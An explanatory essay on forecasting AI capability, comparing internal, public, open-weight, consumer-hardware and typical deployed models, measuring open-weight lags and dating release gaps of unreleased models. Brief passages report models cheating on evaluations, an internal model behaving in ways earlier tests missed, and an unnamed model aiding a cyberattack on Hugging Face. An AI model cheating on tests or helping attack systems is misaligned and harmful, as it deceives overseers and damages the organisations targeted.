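# Frontier capability and typical deployed capability as separate forecasting targets

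## The best model and the typical model as two things to forecast

Forecasters often ask when AI will be able to do a particular task, such as preparing a tax return or breaking into a web browser. The question has several correct answers because "AI" can mean the strongest model a developer has internally, the strongest the public can use, the strongest anyone can download, the strongest that runs on one chip in a home computer, or the model a typical person uses. These models can gain the same ability many months apart.

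Epoch AI, a research organisation, rates models on a single scale of general capability, and GPT-5 scores 150 on it. The public could first use a model at that level in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI had one internally before then, on a date outsiders do not know. No model that strong was available to download until April 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151. Two models small enough to run on one gaming chip came out the same month, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored only 145 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B only 142. The date when the typical user reached 150 cannot be read from a table of scores, because it depends on which model that user opens.

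The date that matters depends on the risk. An accident during a developer's own work with a model can happen as soon as the model exists. An attacker outside the company has to wait for a model they can get hold of. Employment changes only once many employers use AI, which may be long after the first demonstration. A forecast can therefore be right about one of these dates and badly wrong about another.

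### Training a model and running it

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using vast amounts of text and other data, to improve the model's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

Inference means running a trained model. The model answers each request one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without changing its weights. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so a company can have a very strong model and still lack the chips to offer it to everyone.

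How a model is run also affects what it can do. Many recent models have a setting for how long they work on a problem before answering. Users can also add a scaffold, meaning tools, prepared instructions and software that splits up the work. The blogger solresol cites an autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasters, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which the five best scaffolded entrants beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus valued good scaffolding at roughly nine months of progress. Two people with the same model weights can therefore have access to quite different capabilities, so a careful forecaster specifies the setup as well as the model.

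### The five levels

The internal frontier is the most capable model that any developer has, released or not. Outsiders see little of it. Epoch AI notes that leading developers do not always release their best models, "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons", and its scale covers only models with enough public test results. Its data from May 2026 list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased", with no score.

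The public frontier is the most capable model that outsiders can use, usually through a paid service. Customers send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the weights. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The third level is the best such model at a given date. The largest open-weight models, as solresol points out, usually need a rack of specialised chips that start at $20,000 each, so most private individuals can't afford to run them.

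This is why the best model that runs on one consumer chip is treated as a separate level. In August 2025, Epoch AI defined that level using Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. The card's memory limits the size of the model. Of its roughly 29.8 gibibytes, Epoch set aside 6.6 for the text the model is working on and 2 for supporting software, which leaves about 21 for the weights. With each parameter compressed to about half a byte, that is enough for roughly 40 billion parameters. Fewer fit if the model has to work through long answers, because the text in progress then takes up more memory. Models within the limit were matching the public frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

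Typical deployed capability is the capability of the median system in actual use, which is undefined until the forecaster states what they are counting. If ninety people each ask a free chatbot one question and ten engineers each use a frontier model all day, the median user has the free chatbot, but the median token comes from the frontier model. The median completed task could come from either.

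In solresol's judgement, most people use AI through free services, which often run on small, cheap models. If so, the typical model is far behind the best one. In spring 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI scores at 162, and twelve days later GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores 144. Epoch's table does not record how many people use either model.

The first four levels have a fixed order because the sets of models they cover are nested. Every model that runs on a consumer chip at home is open-weight, outsiders can use every open-weight model, and the internal frontier covers every model that exists. The best model in a set is at least as good as the best in any subset, so the internal frontier can't fall below the public frontier, the public frontier can't fall below the best open-weight model, and the best open-weight model can't fall below the best home model. Typical deployed capability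 is a median, so it has no fixed place in this order. It can be above or below the best home model, depending on what people choose and what they pay for.

### One scale for many models

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark is of little use over long periods because of saturation: nearly every model fails it at first, but a few years or even months later nearly every strong model passes, and the test no longer separates them. Two models may also have no benchmark in common.

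Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised the method behind Epoch's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea resembles chess ratings. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains it, players have ratings and so do chess puzzles, and the difference between the two predicts whether the player will solve the puzzle. Here each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

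score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% far above that point and towards 0% far below it.

Because of this flattening, the same gap in capability can produce a much smaller difference in scores on an easy benchmark than on a harder one. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4, from 2023, and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, a difference of ten percentage points. On a benchmark with the same slope and difficulty 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%, a difference of 24 points.

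Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and a that best matched the scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared because other models were tested on the benchmarks of both. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so the researchers set both using an older benchmark, WinoGrande. For the published ECI, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

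Only differences on this scale are meaningful. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Comparisons between scores from different months need care, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 159 in the May 2026 data and 162 in the September data. The statistical method has also changed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Subtracting Claude Fable 5's September score of 162 from Fable 5.2's November score of 174 would therefore give an unreliable measure of progress.

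The assumption that one number can describe a model is also false. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but they adopted it for simplicity and found that it predicted most benchmark scores fairly well. The exceptions can matter a good deal to a forecast about a particular task. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

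A high score also doesn't guarantee good work in an office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Lag and gap

How far one level trails another can be expressed as a lag or a gap. A capability lag is the number of days or months between one group of models reaching a certain capability and another group reaching it. A capability gap is the difference in score between the two groups on the same date. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the gap is the vertical distance.

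yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, has an example of both, from a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51. That matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5 with 60, so the gap was 9 points.

A lag measured in months can hold steady while the gap in capability grows, so someone who tracks only the lag would miss the change. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year among older models and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A six-month lag amounted to 3 points on the slower trend and amounts to 7 on the faster one.

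Dividing a gap by the yearly rate of progress gives only a rough estimate of the lag. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind in the first five months of 2026, but at 14 points a year, 8 points of progress takes almost seven months. Much of the difference comes from how Epoch defined catching up. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless it was significantly worse. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher gives a lag of six months.

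### Existence, availability and use

Forecasts also conflate three events. A capability exists once some model can perform the task. It is available to a person once they can obtain such a model at a price and on terms they can meet. It is in use once people routinely apply the model to the task.

Whether a model is available always depends on the user. solresol has clients that forbid AI at work and have not yet carried out their plans for a central system. Publicly available frontier models are therefore effectively unavailable to their staff during working hours.

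AI Engineer (2026) reports a forecast by Ahmad Osman that by late 2027, one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Osman specifies the capability, the hardware and the date, so anyone with the card will be able to check the forecast. It is only about availability, and could come true even if nobody used such a model for anything important.

A forecast of access is easily mistaken for a forecast of use. solresol describes a cascade in which abilities appear first in specialist scaffolded systems and then reach general frontier models, open-weight models, cheap or free models, gaming chips and finally ordinary office computers. Some of the delays between steps come from published estimates, while others, such as the one for cheap models, rest on what solresol says "feels about right". The cascade describes only access, and solresol warns at the start that people can have free access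 to AI and still not use it. Yet solresol forecasts that everyone will have tools equal to Claude Fable 5 in late 2029 and concludes directly from this that white-collar work cannot stay the same. That conclusion may well be right, but it needs a forecast of use, which the cascade does not include.

Evidence about use comes from counting people and messages. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and introduces a tool for exploring ChatGPT usage based on metadata from 8.3 million messages. The number of regular users can double while most of them stay on the same free model, and a new record at the public frontier may not immediately change how any of them use AI.

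## How the lag of open-weight models is measured

To find how far open-weight models lag on a given day, take the score of the best one and look up when a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights, first scored as high. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question. Write S(t) for the best open-weight score on date t, and T(s) for the first date on which the public could use a closed model scoring s or more. Then

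lag(t) = t − T(S(t)).

Raschka (2026) made this calculation for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. Its statistical method is similar to the ECI's, but its points are not ECI points. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 93 days.

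On 4 November, the day Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the lag was only 64 days. It grew by 29 days over the next 29 days because nobody published a better open-weight model. Once somebody does, T jumps forward to a more recent date and the lag drops at once, so a chart of the lag has a sawtooth shape. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, the lag would have climbed to about 195 days by 4 November, then fallen to 64 when K3.1 Pro came out.

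Published figures measure the lag at different times. Raschka lists lags on the day of release, when they are lowest: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The chart by yaroslavvb also covers only release days. An average over every day in a period gives a longer lag for the same models because it includes the days between releases, when the lag grows.

A new closed model has no effect on the lag. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro's 337. The lag would still have been 93 days if Anthropic had never released it, because the formula uses only the date a closed model first reached 337.

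The formula also gives an odd result when the closed frontier stands still. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. If an open-weight model exactly as good as GPT-4 had come out eleven months into that year, it would have matched the best model available, yet the formula would have put it eleven months behind. Epoch AI's own lag estimates avoid this by measuring from the most recent date on which the best closed model was no better than the open-weight one. For the hypothetical model, that is its own release date, so the lag is zero. No model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months, so the two methods now differ by less, but three months is still about as long as the lag itself.

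### Levels that open-weight models have not reached

The lag at a score of 337 was 64 days, from 1 September to 4 November. The lag at 368 began in November with Fable 5.2, and no open-weight model had reached that score by 3 December. Its full length was therefore still unknown, and a forecaster could say only that it would be at least as long as the time already elapsed.

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones has varied a great deal, so the next lag may differ from the last. In the data collected by yaroslavvb, DeepSeek V3 matched a closed model in December 2024 after 9.8 months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in April 2026 after 2.2 months. The capability gap they have to close varies too. On Raschka's scale, the closed frontier first reached 323 on 9 June and 337 on 1 September, a gain of 14 points in 84 days. By 3 December it had risen another 31 points.

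An average lag is also biased if it includes only the capability levels that open-weight models have already matched. A level matched in two months enters the average after two months, whereas a level that takes a year is missing from it for a year. Because the longest lags are the most likely to be missing, the average underestimates future lags, especially if lags are getting longer. Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record each of these survival times as at least the time observed so far, and the same method would work here.

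### Estimates of the average lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it put the average for January to May 2026 at four months, or 8 points. The second average covers a much shorter period, so the extra month is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took each day in the period and found when the best closed model had last been "not significantly better" than that day's best open-weight model. To decide this, Epoch drew random samples from its benchmark results and refitted the index to each sample, which gave every model a range of plausible scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, since an open-weight model can pass it while probably being worse. The stricter version,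 which compares the central scores, gives the six-month lag mentioned earlier.

Kimi K3 shows how much this choice matters. It scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The closed frontier passed that score on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by government institutes in Britain and the United States, dates K3's release to 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. Counting from 5 March to 27 July gives a lag of 144 days. But the 90% ranges of the two scores overlap heavily (155 to 160 for K3, 156 to 161 for GPT-5.4 Pro). If the two models count as level, the lag starts on 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out with a score of 161.7, and is 95 days. The treatment of a difference of just over one point therefore changes the lag by seven weeks. The choice of release date matters less, since counting to 16 July, when K3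 was already usable as a service, would shorten either lag by eleven days.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead fits curves to METR's time horizons, and its open-weight curve trails the closed one by about 4.4 months. This is close to Epoch's estimate of four months, although Mozilla describes its computation as a simplified reproduction.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue against using one set of benchmarks for all years, because each benchmark was designed to separate the models of its own period. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose about four benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model. They put the lag for reasoning at 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview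 in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. For agents, they put it at 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

They conclude that catching up takes half as long in each era as in the one before. Three eras are very few for such a rule, and the last step is a halving only if one starts from Opus 4.5. The result also depends on the choice of tests. On Raschka's scale, the original DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025 was 130 days behind, exactly the time since o1-preview's release, whereas the same catch-up took 8.5 months on the other set of benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues also measure how long other developers need to reproduce a new kind of model, which is narrower than an average lag.

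### One model, four lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. Several groups compared it with closed models at about the same time, so their ways of measuring the lag can be compared on the same model.

| Scores used | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
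| The US government's test suite | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| ECI, central scores of September 2026 (Epoch AI) | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

The first and third rows come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the American institute in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to them in advance so that it could not pick tests by their results. Two were not public. One consists of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and in the other, PortBench, a model must rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

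V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics competitions and a set of science problems, but much lower on the two non-public tests, with 46% against 63% on the puzzles and 44% against 60% on PortBench. On CAISI's combined scale, 200 points correspond to a threefold change in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were therefore about twelve times V4 Pro's.

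One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that a developer can build many practice exercises that closely resemble the tasks in a public benchmark. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. All developers can tune to public tests, so tuning distorts the measured lag only if makers of open-weight models do more of it. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and it warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

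CAISI's results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the private tests differ from the public ones in other ways. V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored between 92% and 100% on the mathematics competitions, so those tests could show little difference between them. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 percentage points on hacking challenges that CAISI drew from a university's training platform. Perhaps long, difficult tasks separate these models better than short ones do, whether or not the tasks are secret. To settle this, an evaluator would have to split one benchmark into two equally hard halves, publish one, keep the other private and compare the lags a year later.

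An evaluator can also make an open-weight model look worse than it is by setting it up badly, since anyone can run it on any hardware with any settings. CAISI guarded against this by using DeepSeek's recommended settings and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

The lag in the last row of the table has a different cause. The ECI gives the longest lag of the four even though it depends heavily on public benchmarks. Between August and November 2025, the top closed-model score on this index rose only from 150.0 (GPT-5) to 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro), before Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1. V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below that flat stretch. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0, just above it, and its lag by the same rule is five months. A difference of less than two points, well within the uncertainty of the scores, therefore changes the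 lag by three and a half months. This makes the lag of any single model unreliable, and averages over many days or many models are safer.

The measured lag also depends on the subject of the test. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top a ranking of website coding in which people vote for the better result. But it was far behind on the hardest problems of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag on cybersecurity than Epoch's general average.

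All these estimates measure the lag from the date the public could first use a closed model. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the internal frontier is longer by an unknown amount.

### From lag to gap

During the lag, the closed frontier climbs from the level that the best open-weight model has now to the level that the best closed model has now. It follows that

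gap ≈ lag × average speed of the closed frontier during the lag.

The relation is only approximate, because the frontier moves in steps, but it explains how the gap can widen while the lag shrinks. If open-weight models are ten months behind a frontier that gains 6 ECI points a year, the gap is 5 points. If the lag then falls to five months while the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year, the gap grows to almost 6 points. The blogger thezvi made this point about K3 in *On Kimi K3*. He wrote that "the months are denser now", though there were fewer of them than before, and estimated that K3 was at least four and probably six months behind.

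Epoch's averages for early 2026 fit this rule only if the strict lag is used. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag implies a gap of 7 points, close to the 8 that Epoch measured, whereas a four-month lag implies a gap of under 5. Epoch's 90% range for the gap is 7 to 11 points, so the difference between 7 and 8 may be chance.

The figures from October 2025 fit badly, because three months at 14 points a year is only 3.5 points, half of the 7 that Epoch reported. The mismatch arises because the unit has changed. Epoch illustrated the 7 points with the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which was about 6 points in the data of the time but is only 3 points after later refits of the index. The 7 points of 2025 and the 8 points of 2026 are therefore in different units, and comparing them doesn't show whether the gap grew.

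The rule can also overestimate the gap. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla put the gap at five ECI points, the distance between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. By the strict measure K3 was then 180 days behind, which at 14 points a year would mean a gap of 7 points. The actual gap was smaller because no closed model in Epoch's data had set a record since 9 June, leaving the frontier almost 3 points below its trend line. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that same day. In November Fable 5.2 scored 174, against a trend line of about 168, although that score comes from a later version of the index. Because a yearly speed averages over such pauses and jumps, the actual gap on any one day can be well above or below the gap it implies.

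A lag in months corresponds to a ratio of task lengths. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every d months, they can handle tasks 2^(lag/d) times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, give a ratio of 1.74. At that ratio, if open-weight models could handle four-hour tasks, closed models would handle tasks of about seven hours.

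When Mozilla launched its report in July 2026, it announced that the performance gap had narrowed to "just 3%". Percentages are best avoided because a percentage of an index score depends on where the index's zero is set, and Epoch AI calls its own scale arbitrary. K3 scores 5 points below Fable 5, or about 3% of Fable 5's score. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same 5 points would be 8%.

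### The forecast of zero lag

On 22 June 2026, Jamie Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, published a post titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to plot the lag of open-weight models over time. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026.

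Dborin then questioned this forecast by repeating the calculation for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available, plotting the spread of lags month by month, and fitting a line to their average. The line was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The coding index accounted for much of the improvement, as its lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

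The two results are compatible because the lag of an average score is different from the average of the lags on each test. Suppose an index is the mean of a coding test and a science test, and a closed model scored 50 on both in January. An open-weight model that scores 65 on coding and 35 on science in June also has a mean of 50, so it is five months behind on the index, but it may be years behind in science. Averaging the lags gives each test the same weight, however fast its scores are changing. If the lag on one of 18 measures falls by 13 months, the average falls by only 0.7 months, and small increases on other measures can cancel that.

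The flat line also has weaknesses. Its 18 measures overlap, since they include the Intelligence Index and the coding index alongside individual coding tests. Some, such as MATH-500, are old tests on which strong models no longer differ much. The flat line is still a better summary than the falling line, because no single subject can dominate the average.

On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's calculation, which used a different scale from Dborin's. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its Intelligence Index and, according to the website Globaia, re-scored only the newest models for version 5, so nobody can simply extend the original chart. But the forecast was wrong even allowing for the difference in scales, because the lag on the Progress Index was more than two months even on the day Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

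In yaroslavvb's data from the same Intelligence Index, the lag was smallest, at 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April, and had risen to 3.4 months by the time of GLM-5.2 in June. A straight line through a long decline gives little weight to a recent rise like this. It also treats the last two months of lag like any others, although they are a different kind of challenge to close. The developer of an open-weight model can go from ten months behind to five by matching something that others have already built, but the lag formula gives zero only if the model's score is one that no closed model had reached before the day of its release.

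Mozilla's September figures also imply a crossing, although Mozilla presents them only as a description of the lag. In its fit, task lengths double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would close the 1.74-fold gap in about eleven months, in the second half of 2027. That date, like Dborin's, depends on both groups of developers keeping up their past rates until then.

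## The models that developers have not released

The lags in the previous section all start on the day outsiders could first use a closed model, so they leave out the release gap, the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and the model's general availability. Outsiders usually know when a model became generally available but not when its developer began using it.

### From training to release

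Developers save copies of a model during training, and staff can start working with an early copy before the final version exists. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether that version might damage the company's internal systems.

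Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and often lets outside evaluators do the same. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its time-horizon test typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Several evaluators can work at once, so testing alone need not take months.

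If the tests reveal a danger, the developer has to build safeguards, which can take any length of time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it needs stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Willison, 2026), 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying users were to follow within days.

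Safety concerns can also interrupt training. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Such a pause lengthens the release gap only if staff are already using an early version. Otherwise it delays the internal model and the public one equally.

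If the developer has too few chips to serve every customer, it can delay the release, charge a high price, or distill the model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. It may also time the launch to suit investors or respond to a rival. A government may ask for a delay too, and the time it takes to decide, like the time needed to build safeguards, is not fixed.

### Dating Claude Mythos

Outsiders can use dated evidence to bound a release gap. If a document shows that a model existed on day a, and the public got it on day b, the gap is at least b − a. If the public still doesn't have it on day c, the gap is at least c − a. An upper bound is harder to find because it requires evidence that nobody used the model before a certain day, and usually only the developer has that evidence.

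Mythos is an unusually clear case because Anthropic published the starting date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff start using an early version | 0 |
| March | METR tests an early version | 5 to 35 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for selected partners | 42 |
| 8 May | METR publishes its result | 73 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 105 |
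| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 on government orders | 108 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 127 |

The Decoder reported the March test in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Without Anthropic's date, the test would have shown only that the model existed by the end of March, and that the gap was therefore at least 70 days. The result would also have come too late to warn anyone, because METR published it a month after Anthropic announced the model. METR's policy is to publish estimates once a model is public, and it cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

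The last two dates come from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal. The public waited 105 days for first access and 127 days for lasting access.

Because the public received a different model, neither figure is strictly the release gap of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes it as a version of a new model, Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners. The 105 days are the time the public waited for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview.

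Mythos Preview also improved between February and April. Epoch AI lists an early internal version and a "much stronger" April version, which the partners received. The April version was ready by 7 April, so the public waited between 63 and 105 days for a model at its level. The release gap is defined as starting at first internal use, so it can overstate how long only insiders had the finished capability.

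The wait for hacking capability continued after 9 June because Fable 5 includes classifiers, programs that detect requests on certain subjects. When one detects a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in this field. Anthropic considers the safeguard extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. A model's hacking capability can therefore be released on a different date from its ordinary programming capability.

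A rival can also end the wait early by releasing a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos in simulated attacks on company networks, so by that measure outsiders had caught up by April. They had not caught up on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 only two or three.

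### Mathematics from unreleased models

A developer sometimes reveals an internal model by publishing its results. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tech Jack Solutions listed the model as "Internal only", with no access for outside programmers.

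The model was still internal two months after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, explains that the company had paused staff access after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and had since restored limited access with new safeguards. The release gap was therefore at least 61 days, plus however long OpenAI had used the model before the announcement.

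GPT-6 Astra may be a comparable public model. Before Astra's release, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had credited ten results in mathematics and computer science to "an internal version of Astra". OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. If Astra is at least as good at mathematics as the May model, the public waited about 106 days from the announcement, almost the same as for Mythos. The wait was shorter if a model released in between was already good enough.

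Giving the same problem to each public model would not be a fair comparison, because the proof has been public since May and a later model may have seen it in training. A fair comparison would need unsolved problems of similar difficulty, or a public model whose training data ends before the announcement.

On 6 October, OpenAI published another large set of results, 722 manuscripts that its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits to an "internal frontier model". GPT-6 Astra had been out for 33 days, so OpenAI had an unreleased model even soon after a major launch. Axios still described the model as unreleased on 24 November, so its release gap is at least 49 days. As with the open-weight lag, an average that leaves out gaps that have not yet closed would be too low.

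The cost of running the model does not seem to explain the delay. Most of the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI already sells ChatGPT Pro, and a heavy user might use roughly that much computing in an afternoon. Offering the model to everyone could still require more chips than OpenAI can spare.

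Mathematical results are selective evidence, because the developer chooses which ones to publish and when. A published result shows that a model existed by a certain date and could do at least one remarkable thing, but not how well it writes software or handles office work. It is not enough to place the model on a general scale such as the ECI.

### Models that may never come out

Some internal models have no planned release, such as Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using it heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely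 trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2.

Developers keep some models internal for reasons other than danger. An experimental version may be useful to staff but not worth turning into a product, especially if a better model is on the way. In other cases, danger is the more likely reason. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

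A model that is never released has no release gap, but the public can still get a different model that is as capable. For a forecaster, the date when that happens matters more than whether the original is released. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, about two and a half weeks after it disclosed Model 2. An outsider would need scores for both models on the same tests to know whether Fable 5.1 was at least as capable as Model 2.

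### Estimates of the gap

*Model access for third-parties*, a post from late June 2026, estimates that public models are "probably" three to six months behind the best internal ones. This is the author's judgement about both the present and the future. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that lag is equivalent to 3.5 to 7 points.

The dated cases fit the lower half of that range. The public waited three and a half months for a model of the Mythos class, and about as long after the unit distance announcement if Astra is the right comparison. Two cases are too few for a reliable average, and both were remarkable enough for the developers to publicise. Less remarkable models may reach the public faster, while models that developers never mention could have been internal for much longer.

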